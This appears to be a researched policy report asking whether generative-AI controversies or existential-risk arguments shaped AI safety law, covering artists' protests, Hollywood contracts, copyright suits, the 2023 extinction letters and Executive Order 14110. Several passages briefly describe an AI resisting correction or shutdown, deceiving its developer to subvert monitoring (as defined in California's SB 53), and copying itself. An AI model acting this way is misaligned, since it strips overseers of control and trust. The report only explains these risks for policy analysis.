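# What moves AI safety policy: public controversy over generative AI or arguments about existential risk

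## The question and what would count as an answer

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request, after training on very large collections of human-made material. It became a mass product when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, two kinds of pressure have pushed governments to regulate AI. One comes from visible harm, meaning harm that has already happened to identifiable people and that journalists can show. Examples include illustrators whose work companies used without asking, women and girls in fake sexual images (deepfakes), and teenagers whose parents blame a chatbot for their suicide. The other comes from theoretical argument, meaning reasoning that future AI systems could be dangerous.

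People who work on AI policy disagree about how much public controversy and arguments about existential risk each help safety policy. Some hold that visible harms lead governments to act where abstract arguments fail, because voters and legislators respond to victims they can name. Others agree but think the result is rules on copyright, likeness and child protection, which don't address the gravest dangers. These claims could both be true. The main disagreement is over whether a law against deepfakes makes a law on the most capable systems more likely, less likely, or has no effect.

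The theoretical argument is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Such a system might pursue aims its makers did not intend, and a capable enough one might stop them from correcting it or switching it off, which would make the mistake irreversible.

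The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, treats this as ordinary risk management. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes a rough ceiling on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, so a critic who only calls an AI catastrophe unlikely has not met the burden of proof. One objection is that no statistics exist from which to calculate the probability. Price replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough expert judgment. Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, a big enough imagined disaster would rule out almost any action. Price grants that this is a reasonable worry in general, but answers that the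 probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends on how good those estimates are, and Price notes that major figures in the field are on both sides.

In this report, AI safety policy means rules or institutions that aim to prevent severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Examples include testing, incident reporting, audits and limits on release. Legislatures often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A law that requires an actor's consent before a studio clones her voice falls outside this definition, but that doesn't mean the harm it addresses matters less.

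### Belief, salience and law

Disputes over whether public pressure "works" often conflate what people believe, how high they rank the issue, and what becomes law. A voter may believe that AI could end in catastrophe and still rank it well below rent and hospital waiting lists when she decides how to vote. Political scientists call that ranking salience. An issue can top the ranking for weeks while the legislature does nothing. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats the gap between salience and law as a separate puzzle, noting that governments can attend to only a few problems and that some policies that reach the agenda never pass.

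School shootings in the United States are the standard example of events that seize attention but seldom change the law. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) attribute this to advocates on bitterly contested issues, who use the surge of attention to promote their own account of the problem and crowd out everyone else's. A jump in news coverage of AI, or a poll in which most respondents say they are worried, is therefore weak evidence about policy.

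A committee can also pass a technical rule that few voters have heard of, and an argument may only need to persuade a few dozen well-placed officials. Low public attention therefore does not show that a theoretical argument had no effect, but it suggests looking for an effect in ministries and legislative offices more than in opinion polls.

### How an event becomes law

The most widely used account of how problems turn into policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams, rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, devise options and pick the best. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and revise over years. The politics stream contains the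 national mood, election results, changes of administration and interest group campaigns, all of which give politicians a motive to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who try to join the streams during a window by attaching a proposal they already favour to a problem that has just become urgent.

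A problem's size has little to do with whether it gets attention. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) reviews three decades of research on Kingdon's framework and separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which exists when people can describe the same problem in more than one way. Evidence reduces uncertainty, but only persuasion settles ambiguity, and until then policymakers do not know which evidence they want. Tobacco control campaigners combined strong science with persuasion, talking about harm to children and recasting smoking as an epidemic. AI is a highly ambiguous policy problem. One minister may see a dispute over intellectual property, another a child-protection failure, and a third a threat on the scale of nuclear war.

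In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out which disasters change political agendas and why. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The definition also requires that the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and that the public learns of the event at practically the same moment as policymakers. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

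Much of the visible harm from generative AI fits the definition badly. Illustrators' loss of commissions, for example, is a trend, and trends reach the agenda through what Kingdon called indicators, which are statistics and complaints that accumulate slowly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, similarly argue that COVID-19 fell outside the classic definition because it built up slowly and experts had expected it, even though it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. A single death or intrusion fits the definition much better than these gradual harms. The definition also covers events that hurt few people but expose a larger danger, so a minor accident could in principle give an existential-risk argument the visible example it lacks.

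We should have modest expectations of any one event. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues found that single events tend not to open windows for policy change; experience of the same failure has to accumulate, sometimes in neighbouring jurisdictions. According to the review, an event has more force if, among other things, it is severe or people can plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it, which lets the responsible officials attribute the harm to chance. Published warnings about AI make that claim harder to sustain.

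### Why the proposal matters as much as the event

Kingdon wrote that once a problem has attention, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Attention lasts weeks or months, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to become acceptable to the specialists, officials and lobbies who can block it. Cairney concludes that politics is largely a matter of people with solutions looking for problems.

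The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska shows the value of having a proposal ready. The spill broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. The deadlock suggests that people had already worked out their positions. The contrasting case in Cairney's review is British "prevention" policy, the idea that public services should intervene early in people's lives. It had wide support, but few people had discussed how to deliver it, and ministers adopted a commitment too vague to carry out in any simple way. Governments in a hurry can also adopt a measure that another country or state has already tested. This shortens the wait, which is one reason to watch how AI bills spread between jurisdictions.

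If Kingdon is right, a theoretical argument can shape the law without persuading the public. People who worry about extinction can draft testing and reporting requirements, then wait for a scandal to draw attention. But their proposal has to address the problem the scandal raised. How advocates frame an event limits which solutions seem relevant and can determine who is in charge. A government that sees tobacco as an epidemic assigns it to the health department, while one that sees it as a commodity assigns it to trade and finance. A dispute over training data is likely to go to copyright officials, who have no reason to take up a bill on dangerous capabilities. This is the best available explanation of how visible harms could steer governments away from severe risks.

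Some evidence points that way. *Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by US state AI committees, found that the committees framed harms as individual rather than systemic, reducing algorithmic bias, for example, to a requirement for model risk assessments. Industry had disproportionate weight among the contributors, and the reports largely omitted the option of slowing or refusing AI. This evidence is suggestive at most, because committee reports are not statutes and the systemic questions in the study concern the structure of society more than loss of control over frontier models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identify a related bias in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. A government that demands very strong evidence before it regulates will systematically neglect certain risks. The tobacco industry exploited such demands around 1965, and the fossil fuel industry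 did so around 1985. Such a standard plainly disadvantages dangers that have not yet produced victims.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for a more hopeful possibility, an "incompletely theorized agreement" in which people back the same policy for different reasons. Limits on publishing risky AI research could appeal both to someone who fears new tools for criminals and to someone who fears the open development of far more advanced systems. Casper and colleagues propose another policy that rival camps could share. They argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence about AI risks, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Both papers describe what the camps could agree on, but we need the historical record to tell whether they agreed on actual bills.

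### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare a copyright fight in London with a frontier-model bill in Sacramento.

1. What drew attention?
2. What did the government enact?
3. Does the measure bind frontier developers on severe risks?
4. Did it last?
5. What would probably have happened without the pressure?

The enactment test excludes speeches, summits and bills that die in committee, but even a statute may change little. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

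Whether a measure binds frontier developers on severe risks often depends on a definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the events that developers must report under different laws. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In nearly every instance the harm must already have happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds it lists also require harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have to report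 an event to California that injured nobody and that the European definition would leave out. This fourth kind comes directly from the theoretical argument about existential risk, since news stories about victims would not have suggested it.

Whether a rule lasts is a separate question, because attention fades as the costs of acting become clear. A legislature can repeal or postpone a rule. In the United States, Congress can also preempt state rules, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A rule can also remain law without being put into practice. Most countries signed up to the World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control, but Cairney reports that implementation has been highly uneven and in some countries almost non-existent.

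### Why attribution is hard

The last of the five questions is the hardest, because ChatGPT increased both pressures at once by showing millions of people what the technology could do. Artists were protesting against AI images by December 2022, within weeks of its release, and prominent warnings of extinction followed in the first half of 2023. By that autumn, as Price records, existential risk from AI had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, while critics, including the editors of *Nature*, complained that it distracted from present harms. A government that acted in late 2023 had heard both cases. Comparing policy before and after ChatGPT therefore cannot separate the effects of the two pressures from each other, or from the effect of AI systems having become much better.

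Other causes belong to Kingdon's politics stream. A quantitative study of Canadian politics, cited by Cairney, found that elections were the most frequent source of policy windows. A new administration may reverse AI policy for reasons unrelated to generative AI controversy or existential risk, and companies lobby throughout.

Kingdon's framework doesn't help much in sorting this out after the fact, because it is loose enough that a determined writer can find three streams behind almost any law. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 that applied it. Critics have long complained that researchers who apply it don't define its concepts consistently.

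It helps to ask separately why a law passed when it did and why it contains the provisions it does. A scandal may explain the timing, while specialists' writing from years earlier may explain the provisions. Drafts are the best evidence about the provisions, because a scandal cannot have shaped a bill written before it. Public statements are weaker evidence, since politicians often give the popular reason for a decision they made on other grounds. It also helps to compare places where public controversy was strong and arguments about existential risk were nearly absent, or the reverse, though no two legislatures differ in only one respect.

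A death or a lawsuit has a date and is reported in the news, while the slow persuasion of officials leaves few public traces. A history written from newspapers will therefore give events too much credit, and an answer has to correct for that. Advocates focused on generative AI controversies and those focused on existential risk also both have reasons to claim credit for a law. Where the two pressures pushed in the same direction at the same time, the evidence may show only that each contributed.

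## What artists demanded and what they won

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney learn from enormous collections of pictures, most of which their developers took from the web without asking. By late 2022 a user could add a living illustrator's name to a description and get a passable imitation of that illustrator's style. Artists protested on ArtStation, the biggest portfolio website in their trade, which is owned by the game company Epic Games.

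### The protest of December 2022

On December 5, 2022, the artist Alexander Nanitchkov posted a logo of a red prohibition circle over the letters "AI". About a week later another artist, Zakuga Art, shared a version that went viral, and copies soon dominated ArtStation's home page, as the technology magazine Futurism reported. Zakuga said, "No artist gave consent to have their art used. We were not compensated." The logos could not spoil the existing generators' output, despite some people's claims, because developers had already trained those models on older collections.

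The protesters won only opt-outs, which two companies offered voluntarily. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, agreed to let artists withhold their work from future versions. ArtStation promised tags with which artists could refuse AI training, but it would not switch them on by default. According to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*, the site said it did not want to be a gatekeeper whose terms "stifle AI research and commercialization", and some users deleted their accounts in response. With an opt-out, artists have to find out which companies are collecting pictures and object to each of them, whereas an opt-in rule would require developers to ask first.

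The campaign then spread beyond one website. Before the end of December, some artists were reportedly organizing to hire a lobbyist to press for stricter intellectual-property law. In January 2023, the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and another company. That May, the artist and author Molly Crabapple led an open letter asking newsrooms to commit to illustration by people. Hypebeast's *Artists, Writers and Activists Open Petition Against the Use of AI Artwork* reported more than 970 signatories. The signatories warned of the extinction of the working relationship between writers and illustrators.

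Some artists defended generative AI. In September 2023 a group who used it in their own work wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was holding a series of meetings on AI regulation. Creative Commons, which promotes free licensing of creative work, released the letter, and Techdirt's *Artists Who Use AI In Their Work* reproduces much of it. The signatories said that the tools opened art to people without money, able bodies or connections, and that fear of a backlash kept many colleagues quiet. One of them, the art director Rob Sheridan, agreed that corporations would use AI to cut labour costs. He favoured union organising, universal healthcare and a guaranteed income over a ban on AI art tools, which he thought would protect only one trade and shut out small creators.

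This split was about training and tools. The signatories conceded that people could use generative AI to copy existing work exploitatively, and said they had no interest in doing so. That may be part of why legislators found it easier to act on copied voices and faces than on training data.

Over the next four years artists pressed for consent, payment, labels on AI material and job protection. They did best on consent and jobs, and won little on labelling beyond ArtStation's tags and a clause in the Hollywood writers' contract.

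### Job protection in Hollywood

Film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, and actors followed in July. Pay from streaming mattered at least as much as AI in both disputes, but the unions won the most concrete AI rules that any group of American workers had won. Under the writers' 2023 contract, studios may not use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and may not require a writer to use AI. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers came from an AI system. The actors' contract requires studios to get consent and pay for digital replicas, which are AI-generated imitations of a real person's voice or likeness.

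In April 2026 the writers ratified a new contract that keeps the 2023 language on AI and runs to May 2030. It also requires studios to inform the union and negotiate with it if they use writers' material to train commercial generative AI. Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) notes that the studios did not commit to paying for that use. AI was not the writers' main concern by then. Their negotiating co-chair said healthcare had been a top priority from the start, according to Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026), and the studios agreed to put more than $320 million into the health fund.

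The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, settled in the same spring without a strike. Its members were newly worried about "synthetic performers", AI-generated actors who are not copies of anyone in particular. One such character, Tilly Norwood, had caused an uproar in 2025. Producers who want to use a synthetic performer must now show that it brings "significant additional value", and the union may negotiate over each planned use. The studios also agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". Neither side defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so the protection depends on how hard the union argues in each case. Only about 19% of eligible members voted on the contract. Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* that the union's members also ratified four-year television animation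 agreements in October.

The unions would probably have won much less without the strikes, because studios had no other pressing reason to give up a way of cutting costs. But the contracts are irrelevant as safety policy. They bind studios as customers for AI and don't require developers of frontier models to test them, report failures or delay releases. A studio that breaks a contract wrongs a writer or an actor but doesn't make anyone else less safe.

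### Consent to copies of a voice or face

Tennessee, the centre of the American country-music industry, passed the best-known early law against voice cloning. Governor Bill Lee signed the ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security, in March 2024. State law already stopped businesses from exploiting a person's name, photograph or likeness without permission, and the Act extended this protection to the voice, including simulations of it. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is making unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. That clause covers AI developers who specialise in cloning, but not developers of general-purpose models that can imitate a singer, because imitation isn't those models' primary purpose. The Act later mattered in Congress during the fight over a federal ban on state AI laws.

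California followed in September 2024 with two laws that SAG-AFTRA had supported. AB 2602 applies to contract terms that let a studio scan an actor and use the scan in place of work she would have done in person. A court may not enforce such a term if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for her. AB 1836 generally requires producers to get permission from whoever controls a deceased performer's rights before putting a digital replica of the performer into a film or recording. A producer who goes ahead without the required permission owes damages. All three state laws have taken effect.

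At the federal level, the main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give every person a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the right could last up to 70 years after death and that platforms could owe up to $750,000 for each work. Enforcement would rely mainly on takedown notices, and Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* describes the procedure. A person who finds a fake asks the platform to remove it. Whoever posted it can file a counter-notice, for instance because the person depicted had authorised it or because it is parody. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material if the complainant doesn't sue within 14 days. Knowingly filing a false counter-notice would cost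 at least $25,000.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026. Three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, and Ted Cruz wanted protection for political satire. By then the bill was no longer mainly for artists. Its sponsor, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, spoke of scammers, online predators and students as well as songwriters, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported the vote alongside wider efforts to protect children online.

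That breadth has not yet produced a law. The present Congress ends on January 3, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again. The Senate can still pass uncontroversial bills quickly by unanimous consent, as it did with a boxing bill after the November elections (Goldberg, *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*). But a single senator can block unanimous consent, and senators have already raised objections of principle to NO FAKES.

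AI developers are among the bill's supporters. They have good reason to support it, because it mostly puts duties on people who make or post unauthorised replicas and on the platforms that host them, and does not regulate training. These laws do some good against fraud, and a convincing cloned voice could play a part in a serious attack. But none of them requires a developer to find out what a model can do before releasing it. Takedown notices also work only against people or companies that a court can reach, so they are useless against a system that its developer can no longer control.

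### Payment, and what it cost one developer

Artists' lawsuits have moved slowly. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of Andersen's case in 2023. The plaintiffs refiled with new members, including the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, and in August 2024 Orrick let the core claims go ahead. OODA Loop's *AI's legal reckoning is one step closer* (2024) explains that the case could then enter discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents. Those documents might reveal more about how the companies built their tools than the public usually learns. But copyright plaintiffs ask for documents about where the pictures came from and have no reason to ask about dangerous capabilities.

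*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the courts had not settled the general question of whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. American law permits some copying without a licence as fair use, which depends partly on whether the new use transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original.

The biggest payment so far came from a case about books. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was buying print books and scanning them, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them in a permanent central collection was not. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), he did not decide whether a company may pirate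 a book purely to train on it. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026.

The settlement covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 for each. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reported that the judge awarded the lawyers a little over $101 million. That leaves about $2,900 a work before other expenses and before authors and publishers divide it. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work in the worst cases. At that rate these works would have cost Anthropic $72 billion, so it paid about 2% of the maximum.

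The $1.5 billion settlement was a large expense for Anthropic but small next to the capital spending of big technology companies. In September 2025, the month Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors and that its annualised revenue had passed $5 billion. The settlement equalled about 30% of a year's revenue at that rate, or a little under 12% of the new money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together put around $400 billion into capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres, which means they spent the equivalent of the settlement in less than a day and a half. Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over, so a settlement of the same size would be a much smaller burden today.

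The pace of AI development depends more on what a company must do to avoid future liability than on the size of its last settlement. Anthropic's liability came from piracy, and Alsup had already approved the lawful alternative of buying and scanning books. At an assumed $20 to buy and scan each used book, replacing all seven million pirated copies would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. A developer that follows the ruling gets the same training data at a somewhat higher cost, without training a smaller model or delaying its release.

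The owners of 1,802 works left the settlement to sue for themselves, and Anthropic would owe another $270 million if they all won the maximum. More than 100 of these authors filed one suit in June 2026. EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), a press release from their lawyers, linked the suit to the company's plan to sell shares to the public. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the settlement also leaves open claims over what Claude writes, future conduct and any book missing from the list.

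A ruling against training itself could destroy a company or directly delay development. The potential damages in Bartz ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a court could also order a company to stop using a model. There are some signs that courts could rule this way. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time and rejected fair use. The defendant, ROSS Intelligence, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from a competitor's summaries of court decisions. The judges counted harm to a potential market for training-data licences but expressly distinguished the case from generative AI, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in another case about books, warned that AI output might flood the market badly enough to defeat a fair-use defence in a better-argued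 case. Music publishers made a version of that argument against Anthropic at an October 2026 hearing over song lyrics, which The News International previewed in *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics*. Film studios are also suing Midjourney. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reported that in late November a judge signalled he was inclined to let them argue that the company encouraged users to make infringing images.

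Artists may not be paid even when copyright owners win. Universal and Warner, two of the three biggest record companies, sued the AI music generator Udio in 2024, then settled and licensed recordings to it. The American Federation of Musicians is now suing both record companies, alleging that they licensed its members' recordings "without compensation or credit". Music Business Worldwide's *Court declines to dismiss independent artists’ copyright class action against Udio* covers that claim and a separate suit by musicians who own their recordings and got no deal. Licensing gives the owners of large catalogues an income from AI and therefore a reason to want AI companies to keep growing.

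### Barnett's case against an alliance

Within weeks of the ArtStation protest, people worried about extinction from AI were debating whether to side with the artists. Some thought anything that slowed AI down was worth supporting. In December 2022 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued against this in an online essay. He had little sympathy for the artists' position because he thought nearly free, personalised entertainment would be worth far more than the income it destroyed, but most of his argument doesn't depend on that view.

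1. Progress in AI has several inputs, chiefly computation, data and better algorithms. A law that blocks one of them leaves developers free to advance on the others.
2. The input that a law restricts also affects what kind of AI people build, and some kinds may be easier to control than others. Artists want to restrict data because their grievance is about data. Their rules would hit the dangerous part of AI development only by coincidence.
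3. Regulation is hard to undo. A poor regime that arrives early could stand in the way of a better one.
4. Limits on data could do harm of their own. Researchers who study alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, could get almost any data that wasn't private. Under strict copyright they might lose some of it.

As an extreme case, Barnett imagined a law that allowed commercial models to train only on works whose copyright had expired. Talking to such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. He also mentioned the "overhang" worry, that progress held back by a restriction could arrive all at once when the restriction ends, though his argument did not depend on it. He advised people concerned about extinction not to back a bad proposal just because it seemed better than nothing, unless it was the only chance they would get.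 Since extinction is a natural thing to fear, he thought they would do better to ask openly for rules to prevent it.

He allowed one exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, there might be no time to do anything except help friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which he called desperate but sensible.

The evidence so far supports step 2. The contracts, the replica laws and the settlement all address the artists' own grievances, and none requires a safety test or an incident report. Step 1 is harder to judge, because no American court or legislature has cut off frontier developers' supply of data. Bartz shows that a penalty for piracy doesn't hinder development, but a ban on unlicensed training would probably have slowed it, at least for a while, because language models need so much text.

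The prediction about permanence has not come true so far. Congress has not rewritten copyright law for AI training, the Hollywood contracts expire, and the Bartz settlement releases only claims about past copying. The NO FAKES Act would be permanent and would override some state law, but only on digital replicas, so it would not interfere with a law on frontier models.

Barnett's critics had the stronger argument about alignment research. One pointed out that the most useful data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, was unlikely to be public, so stricter copyright would not take it away. The same critic thought enforcement might even encourage businesses to assemble and sell good datasets, and the record companies' deals with Udio are a small step in that direction. The critic also sensibly wanted people to judge each proposal separately, and considered a duty to label AI content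 slightly good for safety. Artists have won less on labelling than on their other demands.

*Some Thoughts on AI Art*, a more sympathetic essay from within the AI safety field, ranked copyright below unemployment and far below the fate of humanity. It still urged technologists to talk to artists, because copyright might be one of the first issues to bring AI into politics and could shape policy for years. The first prediction was right, since the strikes and the replica laws came early. But the extinction warnings came just as early, so people worried about extinction did not have to wait for artists to get AI onto the political agenda. California's SB 53, which requires reports when models deceive their own developers, supports Barnett's view that these people could ask for what they wanted directly.

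His exception expires in December 2027, and it is too early to know whether it applied. Even if it did, it would have changed little, because an alliance made in desperation helps only if the allies' rules slow AI down, and the rules artists won did not. Only a ruling or law against unlicensed training could have gained time for someone who expected very powerful AI by 2027, and neither has come.

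The reply that has held up best came from an organiser of climate protests, who asked how Barnett knew that artists would reject a good safety proposal when nobody had offered them one. The organiser suggested drafting one, explaining how it would help them, and working with whoever agreed. The organiser also argued that artists would push for legislation anyway, and for worse legislation if they had no advice. Britain's copyright dispute is a better test of that last prediction than anything in the United States. The suggestion to ask artists was tried in 2024, when Hollywood actors and directors signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on severe risks from frontier models that contained nothing about copyright or likeness.

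## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the action that followed

In the spring of 2023, as Hollywood's writers went on strike, two American non-profit organisations published warnings about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute called for a halt to the training of the most powerful models, and the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence warning about extinction. In October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

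### What the two letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not stop AI research in general or take existing products off the market.

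The letter cited both present and future dangers. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build minds that might replace them. Its requests included new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

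Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in late March. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, which artists were already suing. The institute now counts 31,810 signatories.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on May 30 and asked for much less. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no law, policy or deadline, so people who disagreed about those could still sign it. The center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the first day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

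### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the pause letter what had persuaded them. The two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears.

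Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but valued it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but saw that the famous names could give it public impact. Others hoped to alert regulators, or to give companies an excuse to be careful without losing face to their competitors.

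Most of the interviewees mentioned job losses. They also worried about misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, the concentration of power in a few companies, and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. Baeza-Yates cited a suicide in Belgium that a chatbot may have encouraged. But a few shared the letter's main fear. The software researcher James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

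This was coursework and was not peer reviewed. About three-quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute, and the students made a special effort to reach signatories at MIT, so their figures cannot show what share of all signatories feared extinction. But the interviews are good evidence that not every signatory was endorsing the theoretical argument. The signatories formed roughly the mixed coalition that *Bridging the Gap* had recommended. They agreed that companies were moving too fast and that AI needed some regulation, but they disagreed widely on how much. One interviewee did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while Koppel thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

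### The voluntary commitments

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet, lists the administration's meetings, starting with the companies. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July.

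On July 21, those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Other promises covered watermarking, public reports on what models could do, and research on bias and privacy. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced more signatories and described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

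The detailed text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered both kinds of danger. Companies would examine whether a model was biased and whether it could help people make biological or chemical weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. Biden spoke of labelling altered content, rooting out discrimination and protecting children when he announced the first commitments, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). These visible harms were easier to explain in a speech, though much of the testing concerned other dangers.

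None of this was enforceable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding rules (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to robocalls. Its most important term for severe risks is "dual-use foundation model", which means a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security,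 the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The order invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing such models. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government wrote its own guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

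Until Commerce could write a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

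| Danger | Main action in the order | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Reports on training, security and test results | Developers of models above the threshold |
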